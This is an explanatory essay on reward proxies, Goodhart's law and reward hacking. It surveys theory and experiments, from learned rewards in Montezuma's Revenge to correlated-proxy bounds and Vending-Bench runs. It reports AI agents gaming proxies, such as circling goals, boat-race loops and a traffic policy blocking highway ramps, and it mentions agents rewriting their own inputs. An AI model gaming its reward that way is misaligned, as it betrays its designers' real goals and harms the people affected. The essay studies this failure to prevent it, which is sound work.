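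A reward can end up including the value of what an action leads to, even if nobody intended it to. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. An assistant that assumes she likes them will serve more vegetables, when she might have preferred a healthier ice cream. A common way to train AI systems has a similar flaw. People compare short stretches of behavior, and the system infers rewards that would explain their choices. This method assumes people judge only the rewards within each stretch, but they also consider where the behavior is leading.

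Marklund and colleagues prove that if people do this, a system that learns from enough comparisons of single steps will learn the value of each state, up to a constant, instead of the reward. In the contractor example, a program trained this way would prepare the same bid forever. Comparisons of longer stretches teach it a mixture of value and reward, which can be just as harmful.

They also discuss an agent that other researchers trained to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a learned reward. To finish the level, the agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high when the agent moved up the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Hand-written rewards have caused similar problems. A program steering a simulated bicycle earned rewards for moving closer to its goal, and learned to circle the goal without reaching it. In a boat-racing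 game, a program earned rewards for hitting targets along the course, and drove in circles hitting the same ones.

An environment is vulnerable if the high-reward state is hard to revisit and the agent can stay indefinitely in a state with high value but low reward. Winning building contracts meets both conditions. Selling umbrellas doesn't meet the first, because a seller who makes a sale can soon make another. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. If it gets rewards when a patient resists the urge for a minute, but no more rewards once the patient is cured, it may keep asking the patient to resist for a minute and never for an hour.

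Their theorem applies only to the three-state example. They acknowledge that rewards learned in practice are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value, and leave a more general result to future work. The games make the mechanism plausible but don't show how often it occurs.

### How much of the goal is done

Estimates of progress can also be useful to an agent that receives no reward for making progress. A shop owner with two unfinished projects and one free week might choose to finish the one that is nearly done. *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents* (Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith, 2022) proposes ways for a program to make such estimates. The paper deals with agents that keep explicit beliefs, goals and plans, and it distinguishes the effort an agent has spent from what it has accomplished.

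To measure effort, the agent divides the amount of each resource it has used by that amount plus what it still needs, then averages over the resources. If there are several ways to finish, it makes one estimate from the least it might need and another from the most. In their example, a Mars rover has studied one rock and still has to survey a canyon. It has used 1 drill bit, 40 units of memory and 150 seconds. It needs at least another 120 units of memory and 480 seconds, so its effort is

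$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{1}+\frac{40}{160}+\frac{150}{630}\right)\approx49.6\%.$$

If it turns out to need the most of everything, the figure is 28.6%.

The agent measures accomplishment by counting the effects it has brought about. The survey succeeds when the rover has both listed the targets in the canyon and measured one. Once it has made the list, it is 50% done. If the agent also counts positioning its arm, which it must do before measuring, the figure is 33%. If it also counts the results of both possible measuring methods, though it needs only one, the figure is 20%. All three figures describe the same rover at the same moment, so a percentage means little unless people know which effects the agent counted.

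The estimates can also fall as work proceeds. At one point the rover's effort on the whole mission is 88.6%, but it drops to 58.3% when the rover decides to measure the last target by drilling. Drilling requires a drill bit, and because the rover has used none so far in this run, the new resource enters the average at 0%. The rover hasn't lost any work, and the share of the mission's success conditions that it has met stays at 75% throughout.

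Harland and colleagues point out that an agent can use a lot of resources and make little progress. Waste can even increase progress as measured by their formula. Suppose a shop owner has spent $900 on a new shop and expects to spend another $100, so the shop is 90% complete by effort. She then wastes $300 and still needs to spend $100. She has now spent $1,200 of an expected $1,300, so the shop is 92% complete by the same measure.

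Counting effects avoids this error, but the designer has to list the effects that make up success. That is easy enough when the goal is for a rover to measure a rock. An owner who wants to make money could list signing a lease, buying stock, opening the shop and ending the year in profit. On opening day she would have done three of the four, and the program would report her goal as 75% complete, though she had not yet sold anything.

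## What happens when the signal is pursued in place of the goal

Suppose the owner of a new shop counts signing a lease, receiving stock and opening as three-quarters of the way to making money. The count does little harm if she keeps it to herself. But if she hires a manager to open more shops and pays a bonus for each step, she will probably get a lot of leases, deliveries and openings, whether or not the shops make money.

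People usually call this Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" when people try to use it to control something. For example, a central bank might notice that spending rises and falls with the amount of money in certain bank accounts, and try to control spending by restricting those accounts. People may then keep their money elsewhere and spend as before. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits Marilyn Strathern with the more familiar version, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

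A measure can stay reliable after it becomes a target. A sprinter who aims for a certain time can still trust the stopwatch, so the familiar version of Goodhart's law is too strong if taken literally. Whether a measure fails depends on how it is related to the goal. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms of failure, which often occur together: noise, extremes, broken causation and the responses of other agents.

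### Choosing the luckiest

Suppose an investor wants to buy one of 100 shops, and her only signal is each shop's profit last year, $M=V+X$, where $V$ is how good the shop really is and $X$ is the luck it had that year. Assume $V$ and $X$ are independent and standard normal, so each averages 0 and lies between −1 and 1 about two-thirds of the time.

A shop with a signal of 3 may be very good, very lucky or some of both. Since quality and luck vary equally, the best estimate is that each contributed half:

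$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid M=m]=\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2}\,m=\frac{m}{2},$$

where $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_X^2$ are the variances of quality and luck, both 1 here. The shop's expected true value is therefore 1.5.

The highest of 100 standard normal values averages about 2.5. The signals are $\sqrt2$ times as spread out, so the highest signal averages about 3.5, and the shop with that signal has an expected true value of about 1.8. An investor who could see true values would average about 2.5, and one who chose at random would average 0. The signal is therefore very useful, but the shop will probably do much worse than last year's profits suggested.

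*Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives the general rule that if the correlation between signal and value is $\rho$, a share $\rho^2$ of the apparent gain is real and the rest is noise. Here $\rho^2$ is 1/2, so half the apparent gain is real, however many shops the investor looks at. She would have to look at about 3,000 shops to do as well as someone who could see the true values of 100.

Manheim and Garrabrant say that this effect is unavoidable with an inexact measure, but the investor can allow for it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that noise is the easiest of the four mechanisms to beat, because Bayesian reasoning corrects for it. The correction can also change which shop she should buy. Suppose one shop has a signal of 3 and another has a signal of 2.5, but the second signal averages several years of profits, so its error variance is only 1/4. The second shop's expected value is $2.5/1.25=2$,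 which is higher than the first shop's 1.5.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that Goodhart's original law does not seem to be about noise. That seems right, since the expected value of the chosen shop in this example keeps rising, rather than collapsing, as the investor looks at more shops.

### Outside the range of the records

A relationship that holds in the ordinary range may fail at the extremes, and pursuing the highest signal tends to lead there. Suppose a shop's monthly profit from $x$ advertisements is $50x-x^2$ dollars. The owner has tried one to five advertisements, which brought in $49, $96, $141, $184 and $225. A straight line that rises by $44 per advertisement fits these figures to within $2 and predicts a profit of about $2,200 from 50 advertisements. In fact, profit peaks at 25 advertisements and falls to zero at 50.

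Manheim and Garrabrant call this *model insufficiency*. One formula describes the whole range, but the owner's records are too limited to reveal it. In other cases, the relationship itself changes at some point, which they call a *change in regime*. A runner whose races go better after longer training weeks may train twice as long as ever before, get injured, and miss the race. More data from the usual weeks would have made the relationship look more certain without revealing the risk of injury. *Embedded Agency* likens the problem of noise to interpolation and the problem of extremes to extrapolation. Extremes are harder to anticipate because a system may behave very differently as it scales up, with little or no warning.

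### Changing the signal without changing the goal

The investor only chooses among existing shops, but someone who acts to raise a signal can also break the connection that made it informative. Manheim and Garrabrant describe three ways this can happen.

Sometimes the signal and the goal share a cause. Fit rowers tend to do well both on a rowing machine and in races, so a coach can use machine scores to help choose who races. If the coach gets the whole crew as fit as possible, the remaining differences in scores come from other things, such as technique on the machine, and are a poor guide to who should race. The crew may still be faster than before, so a weaker relationship between machine scores and race results does not mean that the training failed.

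In other cases, the goal affects the signal through an intermediate step. A good restaurant satisfies its customers, who write good reviews. If the owner pays people to write good reviews, the rating goes up without the food getting better. Diners can still rely on reviews to choose among restaurants whose owners haven't interfered with them.

Finally, someone can set the signal directly. A shop owner who wants more cash in the bank on December 31 can put off paying December's bills until January. An agent does the same thing when it uses a delusion box, which lets it rewrite its own inputs. An action can even improve the signal while making the real outcome worse, which is known as the surrogate paradox.

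### People who know the measure

Other people may respond to the choice of a measure. According to *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018), the authorities in French-colonial Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails, assuming that each tail meant a dead rat. Rat catchers cut off the tails and let the rats go so that they could breed and produce more tails. Tails were therefore a poor measure of dead rats, even though the catchers' measure of their own success at making money worked very well.

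Manheim and Garrabrant call this a *cobra effect*, after a similar story about a bounty on cobras in colonial India, which they say may be a legend. In a cobra effect, the person using the measure also creates the incentive to distort it. Even when that person creates no incentive, others can distort the measure if they know how that person will use it. For example, a company that knows investors buy funds with good records could start 32 funds, each with an even chance of beating the market every year. On average, one will beat the market five years in a row, and the company can advertise that one. The advertised figures would be true, but they would not be evidence of skill.

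Competition gives people similar reasons to distort a measure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and rise in the rankings.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that "adversarial," Manheim and Garrabrant's name for this mechanism, is too broad a category. Other people can produce any of the earlier effects, as the fund company does with noise and the rat catchers do with causation. But the category is still useful in practice, because a measure that other people can influence may get worse when the investor announces that she is using it, whereas her announcement doesn't make a noisy measure any noisier.

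### When harder selection stops helping

With normally distributed luck, the investor gains from every extra shop she looks at. Suppose instead that her figures contain no luck at all, but one record in 1,000 has a typing error that adds an enormous amount to the profit. The errors vary so much in size that the shop with the largest one always comes out on top, whatever its real quality. Here is the expected true value of the shop she would choose:

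| Shops she looks at | If she sees true value | With normal errors | With rare, enormous errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

When an investor chooses among 10 shops, there is a 99% chance that none of the records has an error. Among 10,000 shops, at least one record almost certainly has an error, and her choice is no better than a random one. The figures prone to typing errors are the better of the two signals for 10 or 100 shops but the worse for 1,000. If she compared the signals in a trial on 100 shops, she would pick the wrong one for a search of 10,000.

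Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. Roughly, an error is *heavy-tailed* if very large values are rare but not nearly as rare as they would be under a normal distribution. When two such errors add up to a huge total, one of them has usually supplied nearly all of it. Suppose that someone accepts only candidates whose signal is at least $t$. Then

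$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V\mid V+X\ge t]=\mathbb{E}[V],$$

so a sufficiently strict standard does no better than accepting everyone. The result assumes that value and error are independent, that value has a finite average, that the error has a slightly stronger form of heavy tail, and that extreme values are sufficiently rarer than extreme errors. If the error's tail instead thins out fast enough, as a normal distribution's does, and there is no upper limit on value, then the expected value grows without limit as the standard rises.

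Making money complicates this because financial returns are themselves heavy-tailed. If extreme profits are more common than extreme errors, a very high reported profit is more likely to be real. Kwa and colleagues point out that capping a stock-trading program's rewards would limit the effect of errors. But it would also remove the program's incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses beyond the cap, which presumably matter to its owner.

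El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak version of Goodhart's law, under which pursuing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong version, under which it is harmful. They prove that the version that applies depends on the tail of the difference between the measure and the goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a progression from weak to strong as that tail gets heavier relative to the goal. For the investor with typing errors, the strong version applies beyond about 150 shops, where each extra shop lowers the expected value of her choice.

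Thin tails are not enough if the error depends on the true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which $V$ is standard normal and the signal is exact for very good and very bad candidates. For those with $V$ between −1 and 1, it has a normal error with a variance of 4. The errors average zero at every level of $V$, so the signal favors nobody on average. But nearly all the very high signals come from mediocre candidates with large errors, because truly extreme candidates are much rarer. As the standard rises, the expected value of those who pass approaches 1 and then stops rising. (The paper gives this limit as 0, but candidates near 1 need less help from error to pass, so they make up more and more of those who do.)

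Kwa and colleagues also looked at two programs that score text written by language models. The distributions of scores seemed consistent with thin tails, though the researchers could check only a tiny part of the possible texts. Other researchers had found that pursuing such scores too far lowers quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this happens because error and quality are dependent, not because the tails are heavy.

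### A proxy that can never mislead

A cautious designer might look for a proxy that is safe however anyone pursues it. Skalse and colleagues define what that would require. A *policy* is a rule for what to do in each situation. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected total true reward from policy $\pi$, and $J_2(\pi)$ the expected total proxy reward. The pair of rewards is *hackable* if there are two available policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

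$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

Otherwise it is *unhackable*, and a change that raises the proxy can never lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot's only choice is which rooms to clean. It may give the same score to a clean kitchen and a dirty one, but it never gives a higher score to a plan that the owner thinks is worse.

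This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, with probability 1/2, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The first averages 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. The second scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can choose any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. To see why, suppose a shop uses sales as an unhackable proxy for profit. Some policy must then be best by both measures and another worst by both. Both measures can be scaled to run from 0 for the worst policy to 1 for the best. If the measures still differ on some policy, it might score 0.8 on sales and 0.5 on profit. The shop could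 instead toss a weighted coin and follow the best policy with probability 0.65 and the worst one otherwise, which scores 0.65 on both. Switching from the coin to the other policy raises sales but lowers profit, so the proxy is hackable, which contradicts the assumption.

An agent that tosses a coin at the start has to remember the result, so Skalse and colleagues give a harder proof for agents that respond only to the present state. They also show that considering only policies that are nearly the best, or nearly free of randomness, doesn't avoid the problem.

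When the set of policies is finite, useful unhackable proxies usually exist, as the cleaning robot shows. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem that guarantees them. In the corrected version, the policies must differ in more than one way. If each policy is plotted by how often it visits each state and takes each action, the points must not all lie on one line. With two policies, for example, a proxy can only rank them as the true reward does, reverse that ranking or rate them equal. The paper also proves a similar impossibility result for agents that plan with an imperfect model of the world, and finds no comparable guarantee for those agents when the set of policies is finite.

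Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. It would count a dishwashing robot's reward as hackable because the robot could solve climate change while leaving the dishes dirty, which nobody needs to worry about. The definition also ignores how much the true reward falls and how likely an agent is to find the bad policy. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise points out that knowing a proxy is hackable isn't enough to tell whether the resulting policy will do good or harm. Most useful measures never had the kind of guarantee that the theorem rules out.

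### Proxies that leave something out

The man who burned down his house to get rid of the rats had left the house out of his measure of success. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when such an omission is bound to do harm. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and a robot pursues a proxy that includes only some of them. Because resources are limited, the robot can eventually improve the included attributes only by taking resources from the others.

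One example of the model is a service that recommends articles or videos. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention. The designer includes only revenue and engagement in the proxy, because the others are harder to measure.

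Suppose that the service starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, and that nothing can fall below zero. This is what happens as it raises the proxy:

| | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

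At first, the proxy and the true value rise together. Then the proxy keeps rising while the true value falls, and the service ends up worse than it started. A designer who judged the proxy by its early results would have had good reason to keep it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers any proxy that rises with every attribute it lists. They prove that pursuing such a proxy far enough will eventually push the true value below any chosen level if two conditions hold. First, any change to the world, taken far enough, must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This can happen if each attribute becomes less valuable, or harder to increase, as there is more of it. Second, some omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough to do that much damage. If the omitted attributes can do only mild damage, as with the floor of zero here, the loss has a limit.

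The paper also examines two ways to avoid the loss. If the robot can keep every omitted attribute exactly as it was, any gain on a proxy that values the listed attributes correctly is a real gain, but the robot would have to protect things that nobody has listed. Alternatively, the designer can keep changing the proxy to include whatever currently matters most. At the start of the example, a small increase in revenue uses only a seventh as much of the shared budget as the same increase in diversity, so revenue and engagement are the right attributes to pursue. When all four attributes reach 5, they matter equally and the designer should stop. Changing the proxy works only if the robot wastes nothing, changes things slowly enough for the designer to react, and lets the designer step in.

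### Paying for measurable work

Economists had studied a similar problem with human workers. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom consider an employer who wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. The worker will do some of each task for a fixed wage, but extra effort on one task makes the others more of a burden.

Suppose a shop assistant divides the day between selling and helping customers with complaints. The owner can measure effort on selling exactly but can't measure helping. An extra hour of selling brings in $10, and an extra hour of helping brings in $8 of later business. If the owner cared only about sales, she should pay a bonus of $10 for each extra hour of selling. But if each extra hour of selling takes half an hour away from helping, it is worth only $10 − $4 = $6 to the shop, so the bonus should be $6.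 If an hour of helping were worth $20, the best bonus would be zero, even though the owner can measure selling exactly.

With one measured task and one unmeasured task, the best bonus in their model is

$$b=\frac{B_1-kB_2}{1+rc\sigma^2}.$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values of an extra hour on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and $k$ is how much of the unmeasured task each extra hour on the measured one displaces. In the denominator, $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the measurement, $r$ is how much the worker dislikes risk, and $c$ is how quickly the measured task becomes more burdensome. The bonus should be weaker when the measure is noisy, because noise makes the worker's income depend on luck. The value of the displaced work, $kB_2$, is a separate reason for a weak bonus, and measuring sales more accurately doesn't remove it.

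Holmström and Milgrom also consider a worker who doesn't mind how they divide their hours between two tasks. Even a tiny bonus for one task would lead this worker to put all their effort into it and neglect the other. If the employer needs both tasks done, a fixed wage is best. They use the model to explain why many employers pay fixed wages despite having good measures of output, and apply it to proposals to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. One remedy is to have one worker do the measurable tasks for a large bonus and another do the rest for a fixed wage.

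The case for a small bonus or none does not always hold. If doing one task makes the other easier, perhaps because customers buy more from someone who has just solved their problem, then $k$ is negative and the bonus should be larger. A fixed wage also fails if the assistant would neither sell nor help customers without a bonus.

Steven Kerr collected real examples in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975). Universities hope for good teaching but reward research. Directors of orphanages are supposed to place children in good homes, but their budgets and staff may depend on how many children stay. Basketball coaches hope for teamwork, but a college player who wants a professional contract does better to shoot than to pass to a teammate with a clearer shot, even though passing would give the team a better chance of winning.

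Kerr also describes an insurance company that wanted its staff to pay claims accurately. It tracked complaints and how many claims the staff paid within two days. Customers complained when they got too little but generally not when they got too much. Writing to a doctor to clear up a doubt took time. New employees soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

Kerr blamed systems that reward something other than the stated goal partly on a fascination with objective measures and an emphasis on whatever is most visible. But he also allowed for hypocrisy, in which the people in charge are getting what they really want. A university that says it values teaching but rewards only research may be measuring what it wants and misrepresenting its goal. An outsider who sees the mismatch can't tell from that alone whether the measure or the stated goal is wrong.

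### Pursuing a proxy within limits

Proxies can still be worth using. The investor with normal errors was right to use last year's profits, and the recommendation service gained from its proxy for a while. Skalse and colleagues ask for a proxy that can never mislead, but one that improves on present practice may be enough.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a *base policy*, which is some existing way of acting. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward in the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy, so a mediocre result that still beats the base policy doesn't count.

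In one example, a few self-driving cars in a traffic simulation were supposed to shorten everyone's journeys. Average speed is a good proxy for this in ordinary driving, since journeys are shorter when traffic moves faster. But a program trained to raise average speed learned to block the ramps onto the highway. Traffic on the highway sped up, while the cars on the ramps never reached their destinations.

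Ordinary drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so a program that had to stay close to ordinary driving could not have done this. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound that makes the idea precise. Let $r$ be the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy, and $\chi^2$ a measure of how differently the new policy distributes its time over situations and actions. If $g$ is the gain in average proxy reward, in standard deviations, then the gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is at least

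$$\frac{1}{r}\left(g-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}\right).$$

Suppose $r=0.8$ and the proxy has gone up by one standard deviation. If $\chi^2=1$, the true reward has gone up by at least $(1-0.6)/0.8=0.5$. If $\chi^2=4$, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. The same gain in the proxy therefore guarantees a gain in the true reward only when it came from small enough changes.

The researchers tested the idea in several simulations. Here are the median true rewards in three of them, where higher is better:

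| Simulation | Base policy | Proxy without limits | Best result with limits | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

In traffic and insulin, the limited programs got most of the possible improvement. In the pandemic simulation, where the proxy left out the political damage from restrictions, they got about a fifth of it. Staying near the base policy there prevented disaster but ruled out most of the improvement. The table somewhat overstates how well the method would work in practice, because it gives the result for the strength of limit that worked best on the true reward. A designer who can't see the true reward has to guess the right strength, though the bound gives some guidance if the correlation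 is known.

How distance from the base policy is measured also matters. Developers of language models commonly use Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, but Kwa and colleagues prove that limiting it can fail when errors in the score are heavy-tailed. Suppose one in a billion of the base policy's outputs gets a score of 1,000 by mistake. A program that produces such outputs once in every 1,000 tries raises its average score by 1, at a KL divergence of only about 0.01. If one output in a billion billion gets a score of a million, producing those once in every 100,000 tries raises the average by 10, at a KL divergence of about 0.0003. The $\chi^2$ measure would be about 1,000 in the first case and 100 million in the second, so a limit on $\chi^2$ would rule out both.

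Later work extends the same definition. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against every proxy sufficiently correlated with the true reward, instead of just one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct a proxy and proves that the corrected version is not hackable under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. This guarantee is weaker than the one Skalse and colleagues asked for, but a designer can obtain it.

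A designer can also limit how capable the agent is. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, for its own model, that a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the designer has specified the proxy in astronomical detail. But under a further condition, even a proxy with little detail can improve on present results if the agent's abilities are limited enough. The paper calls this Goldilocks' law. Similarly, the investor with typing errors in her records does better with 100 shops than with 10 or 10,000.

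She can't find the right number of shops from the signals alone, because the highest signal keeps rising as she looks at more shops. She would have to try searching different numbers of shops and then find out how good the winners really were. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly recommends testing a proxy under the same pressure that people will later put on it, because not every proxy becomes harmful and pursuing one harder doesn't always make things worse.

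## Experiments with people and machines that judge their own success

A success signal is useful to people only if they can learn from it. Most people have long associated money and points with good things, but they have no such history with many other signals. For example, a shop owner who decides that 50 returning customers make a good month has to start treating that number as good news simply because she chose it.

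*Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes* (McDougle, Ballard and colleagues, 2021) compared how people learn from familiar rewards with how they learn from new abstract images that have no meaning of their own. The images worked as a substitute for rewards. Brain scans also showed reward-like signals in circuits that use dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from rewards.

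Molinaro and Collins, in *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems*, repeated the comparison with a simpler task. Students saw six pictures, such as vegetables or monuments, and had to learn by trial and error which of three keys was correct for each. In some rounds, a correct key brought up "+1" and a wrong one "+0." In others, a correct key brought up one abstract image and a wrong key another. Before each try, the students saw both images, labeled "Goal" and "Nongoal." Here is how often they chose the correct key, where guessing would give about 33%:

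| Goal image | Students | Correct with points | Correct with goal images |
|---|---|---|---|
| New on every try | 90 | 79% | 65% |
| The same throughout | 93 | 79% | 76% |

The students also had to press a separate key whenever they got a point or a goal image, and they almost always did, which showed that they had recognized their success. Recognizing goal images less reliably than points was not noticeably linked to learning less from them. Most of the gap in learning therefore seems to come from what happens after people recognize a success.

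A fixed image may have helped so much because keeping a new goal in mind uses up memory that people need for learning the keys. But the gap in learning speed was no smaller among students who did well on a separate memory test. The students also said that a goal image felt less rewarding than a point. Similarly, a shop owner might count her returning customers correctly every month and still learn less from the count than from the cash in her till.

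These experiments show that people can adopt a success signal because someone tells them to. The experimenters chose the image and showed it only after a correct answer, so the experiments didn't test whether people can find a good signal themselves.

### Simple and complicated signs of success

Some goals have several signs of success. In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2026) gave 54 students rounds with one to four goal images. Only one goal image mattered on each try, and the students saw it beforehand, so they never had to remember more than one at a time. They still learned less well when a round had more goal images.

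In a second experiment, with 51 students, every round had four goal images and four others. The images were figures that differed in shape, color and whether they were solid or empty. In the easy rounds, a single feature, such as being solid, identified the goal images. In the hard rounds, the students needed all three features to identify them. For example, the goal images might be a solid orange diamond, an empty orange circle, a solid green circle and an empty green diamond.

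The students chose the correct key more often in the easy rounds, by 3 to 13 percentage points (95% interval). They also recognized goal images more reliably in those rounds, but the difference in key choices remained after Molinaro and Collins accounted for recognition mistakes. After missing a success with a picture, a student was much less likely to choose the correct key for that picture the next time. False successes were less strongly associated with later mistakes, and that association may have been due to chance.

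Their explanation is that people gradually replace a set of goals with a short rule, such as "solid figures are good," which takes little effort to apply. This gives designers a reason to prefer simple signals, besides their being easier to read. But the short rule in the experiment was exactly right. An owner who replaces "profit after all costs" with "high sales" also gets a rule that is easy to apply, but may quickly learn to sell umbrellas too cheaply.

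### How a goal changes what people see

The same event can be a success for one person and a failure for another. *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) gives the example of two skiers on a slope, one looking for friends and the other trying to win a slalom race. The two will notice different things and find different outcomes rewarding. Marathon runners' satisfaction with their times likewise depends on the times they were aiming for.

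Most experiments on choice ask people to choose the best option, so they can't separate how rewarding an option is from how well it fits the person's goal. In *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates* (2019), Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav sometimes asked people to pick the worst option instead. Across three behavioral studies and a brain-scanning study, how well an option fit the current goal explained people's choices and brain activity better than how rewarding it was. The scans also detected a separate signal of expected reward, so people still registered how good the options were.

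A goal can also bias the judgment of whether someone has reached it. Molinaro and Collins describe a classic study in which Dartmouth and Princeton students watched the same football game, and each group thought its own team had committed fewer fouls. They also describe a more recent experiment in which people saw a face blended with a scene and had to decide which was stronger. People earned money for accurate answers, plus a bonus whenever the correct answer was, say, "face," regardless of what they answered. This gave them a reason to hope for faces but no reason to report one falsely. Their answers and brain activity still leaned toward the category that paid the bonus.

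The pictures were deliberately ambiguous, and people would presumably make fewer such mistakes with clear ones. But evidence about abstract goals is often ambiguous too. An owner who hopes she has made a $5,000 profit may sincerely judge that a box of old umbrellas is worth what she paid for it, though she would be more doubtful if the box were somebody else's.

### Games with a scoring program

An alternative is to write the test down before starting. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) asked people to explore a simulated child's bedroom full of toys and invent a one-player game with a scoring system. The researchers then translated 98 of the games by hand into short programs that could calculate a player's score.

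One player had to throw a block from the rug onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking anything on the desk. A photograph of a block on the desk wouldn't show whether the player had succeeded, because the player might have walked over and put it there. The scoring program can distinguish a throw from a placement because it receives the player's whole sequence of actions as well as the final state of the room.

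Each program had rules for play and for scoring, and some also specified how to set up the room or when the game ended. A separate program, the interpreter, checked recordings of play against these rules and could give credit for partial success. The researchers left out a few rare conditions that were hard to detect. In those cases, they tried to ensure that any errors would be missed successes rather than false ones.

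The researchers also wrote a program to invent new games and asked 100 people to rate some of them and some human games. Ratings did not reliably differ between human games and invented games of a similar type, including ratings of how fun they seemed. People rated more unusual inventions as harder to understand and less fun to play. So programs can describe this kind of goal well enough to produce plausible new examples.

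The success depends partly on which goals the researchers studied. They required games to have a score, and they excluded six that were unclear or incomplete and two that were too complex. Davidson and colleagues note that any goal can be scored by awarding points for achieving it, but a program still has to detect the achievement before it can award the points.

It isn't obvious how to write a program that checks a truly abstract goal such as "I want to do well in school." One suggestion is to use several programs and assign a probability to each. For example, a student might be 60% sure that doing well means getting good grades and 40% sure that it means learning to write well. A year of good grades and bad essays would then score 0.6. This is better than pretending to be certain, but the student still has to choose the candidate definitions and their probabilities, and both programs would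 be wrong if doing well really meant making friends.

### Making money in a simulation

Researchers have also given programs the goal of making money. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a paper from the AI-testing company Andon Labs, examined whether language models could run a simulated vending machine. Each program, or agent, started with $500 and paid $2 a day to operate the machine. It had to find suppliers, order goods by email, set prices, restock the machine and collect the cash. Another language model wrote the suppliers' replies and estimated how customers would respond to prices.

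The main measure of success was net worth, which was the sum of the agent's cash, the cash still in the machine, and the unsold goods at their wholesale price. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages, and one person did the same task for five hours. Here are some of the results:

| Who ran the machine | Average final net worth | Lowest final net worth | Average units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
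| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 |
| Person (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 |

Four of the nine models finished with less than $500 on average, so they would have done better to do nothing for a few days and stop. The person came third, but a single run can't show how much people's results vary. The runs also covered different amounts of simulated time, because each ended after a certain number of messages instead of days.

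The result depended on the measure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the run with the highest net worth, but in that run it kept accumulating goods in storage. When the machine ran low, the model ordered new products instead of using the ones it already had. A different run was the only one of the ten by the two best models to produce a cash balance above the original $500.

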